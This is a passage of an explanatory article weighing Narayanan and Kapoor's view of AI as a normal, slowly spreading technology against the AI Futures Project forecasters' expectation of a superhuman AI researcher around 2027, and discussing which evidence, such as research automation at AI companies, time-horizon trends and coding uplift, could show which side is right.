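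A bigger obstacle to disproving the thesis is that it doesn't put a number on "gradual." Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, as electricity did, but don't say whether it would still count as normal technology if it took eight years. Even if AI spread several times faster than electricity did, an observer might not be able to tell whether their thesis was wrong.

The forecasters are also somewhat hard to prove wrong. Lifland's range in August ran to 2070, so almost nothing that happens in the next ten years can clearly contradict it. In early 2026, the forecasters wrote that it would be hard to be highly confident by the end of that year whether the takeoff would begin in 2027. Some of their specific numbers have been wrong, but they can usually respond by moving the date.

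### What could settle it

Ordinary life in 2027 won't show which side is right, because both expected the year to look much like 2025. In their joint essay, they also agreed that the world would probably still look basically the same in early 2029, with people doing most jobs and AI unable to discover new science independently.

The forecasters' November update has already weakened that agreement. A year earlier, everyone had agreed that strong AGI would probably not come before 2029. At least some of the forecasters now give around even odds or better that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and such AI would be close to the essay's definition of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor might still hold the shared position after the essay's other authors have abandoned it.

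Each side has named things that would count against it:

- Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view has failed, or is no longer useful, if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade of the November 2025 essay. Recursive self-improvement would also count against them, as would the earlier signs that Narayanan listed for Cotra.
- The forecasters thought in the same essay that AI companies would more likely than not automate AI research and reach superintelligence within the decade. Ten years without either would count against them, but it is a long time to wait. Their new forecast offers a much earlier test, since they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

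The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the forecasters are urging companies to slow down. If companies pause and no superhuman researcher appears, the forecast won't have been tested. It will be clearly wrong if they continue at full speed into 2028 without producing one.

Some evidence would only change the forecasters' dates. A comment written for the team under the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives a few examples. A time-horizon trend that was very obviously growing faster than exponentially would make them expect automation much sooner. A solid trend in coding uplift would be better evidence than METR's horizons. Revenue might also help, for example if AI coding tools seemed about to earn more than all software engineers combined. This evidence might not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who would want to know what the software did for its users.

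A more useful disagreement concerns what happens as AI takes over nearly all the tasks in a job. In a Substack note about a chart of automation inside Anthropic, Narayanan predicts that even automating 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs won't cause any sudden change. He expects people to hand over anything they can specify as a task and to keep the work in between, which is hard to define but still essential. He says AI already writes nearly all the code at many software companies. These companies still need engineers, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that their users are better off.

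The forecasters assume nearly the opposite about coding. In their model, AI can eventually do every coding task, because the AI Futures Project thinks it unrealistic that people would always remain better at some important part. Narayanan's account will look much better if a company hands all its specified research tasks to AI and still needs about as many researchers to hold the work together. If the company can do without those researchers and its progress becomes several times faster, the forecasters' account will look much better.

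METR's central estimate for Anthropic is a doubling of the pace, which falls somewhere in between. Both camps had agreed that partly automated research would speed up progress, "but not dramatically so". They didn't define "dramatically". Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", and according to Hyperdimensional, the company told investors that it might soon meet that definition. Narayanan would probably ask whether the faster progress also shows up outside well-specified tasks. He argues in his note that productivity gains are obvious at once, while real scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect, and that researchers who all use similar models may end up with similar ideas. He says it is too early to tell whether this will hurt AI companies.

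His objection is therefore hard to test quickly, even if it is correct. One could compare how much AI companies' models improve on tasks with no scoring function, such as the open research questions Kirgis and colleagues used, before and after the companies automate most of their research. A large, sustained improvement on those tasks would be hard to dismiss as better performance on tests.

In their joint essay in Asterisk, the two camps wrote that they were still working together on metrics that could show which future was coming. The essay doesn't name any metrics, but it calls for companies to report on their latest capabilities and safety incidents, and warns that a secret intelligence explosion could be catastrophic. A good measure of research speed would need the same openness, because the relevant data is inside the companies.
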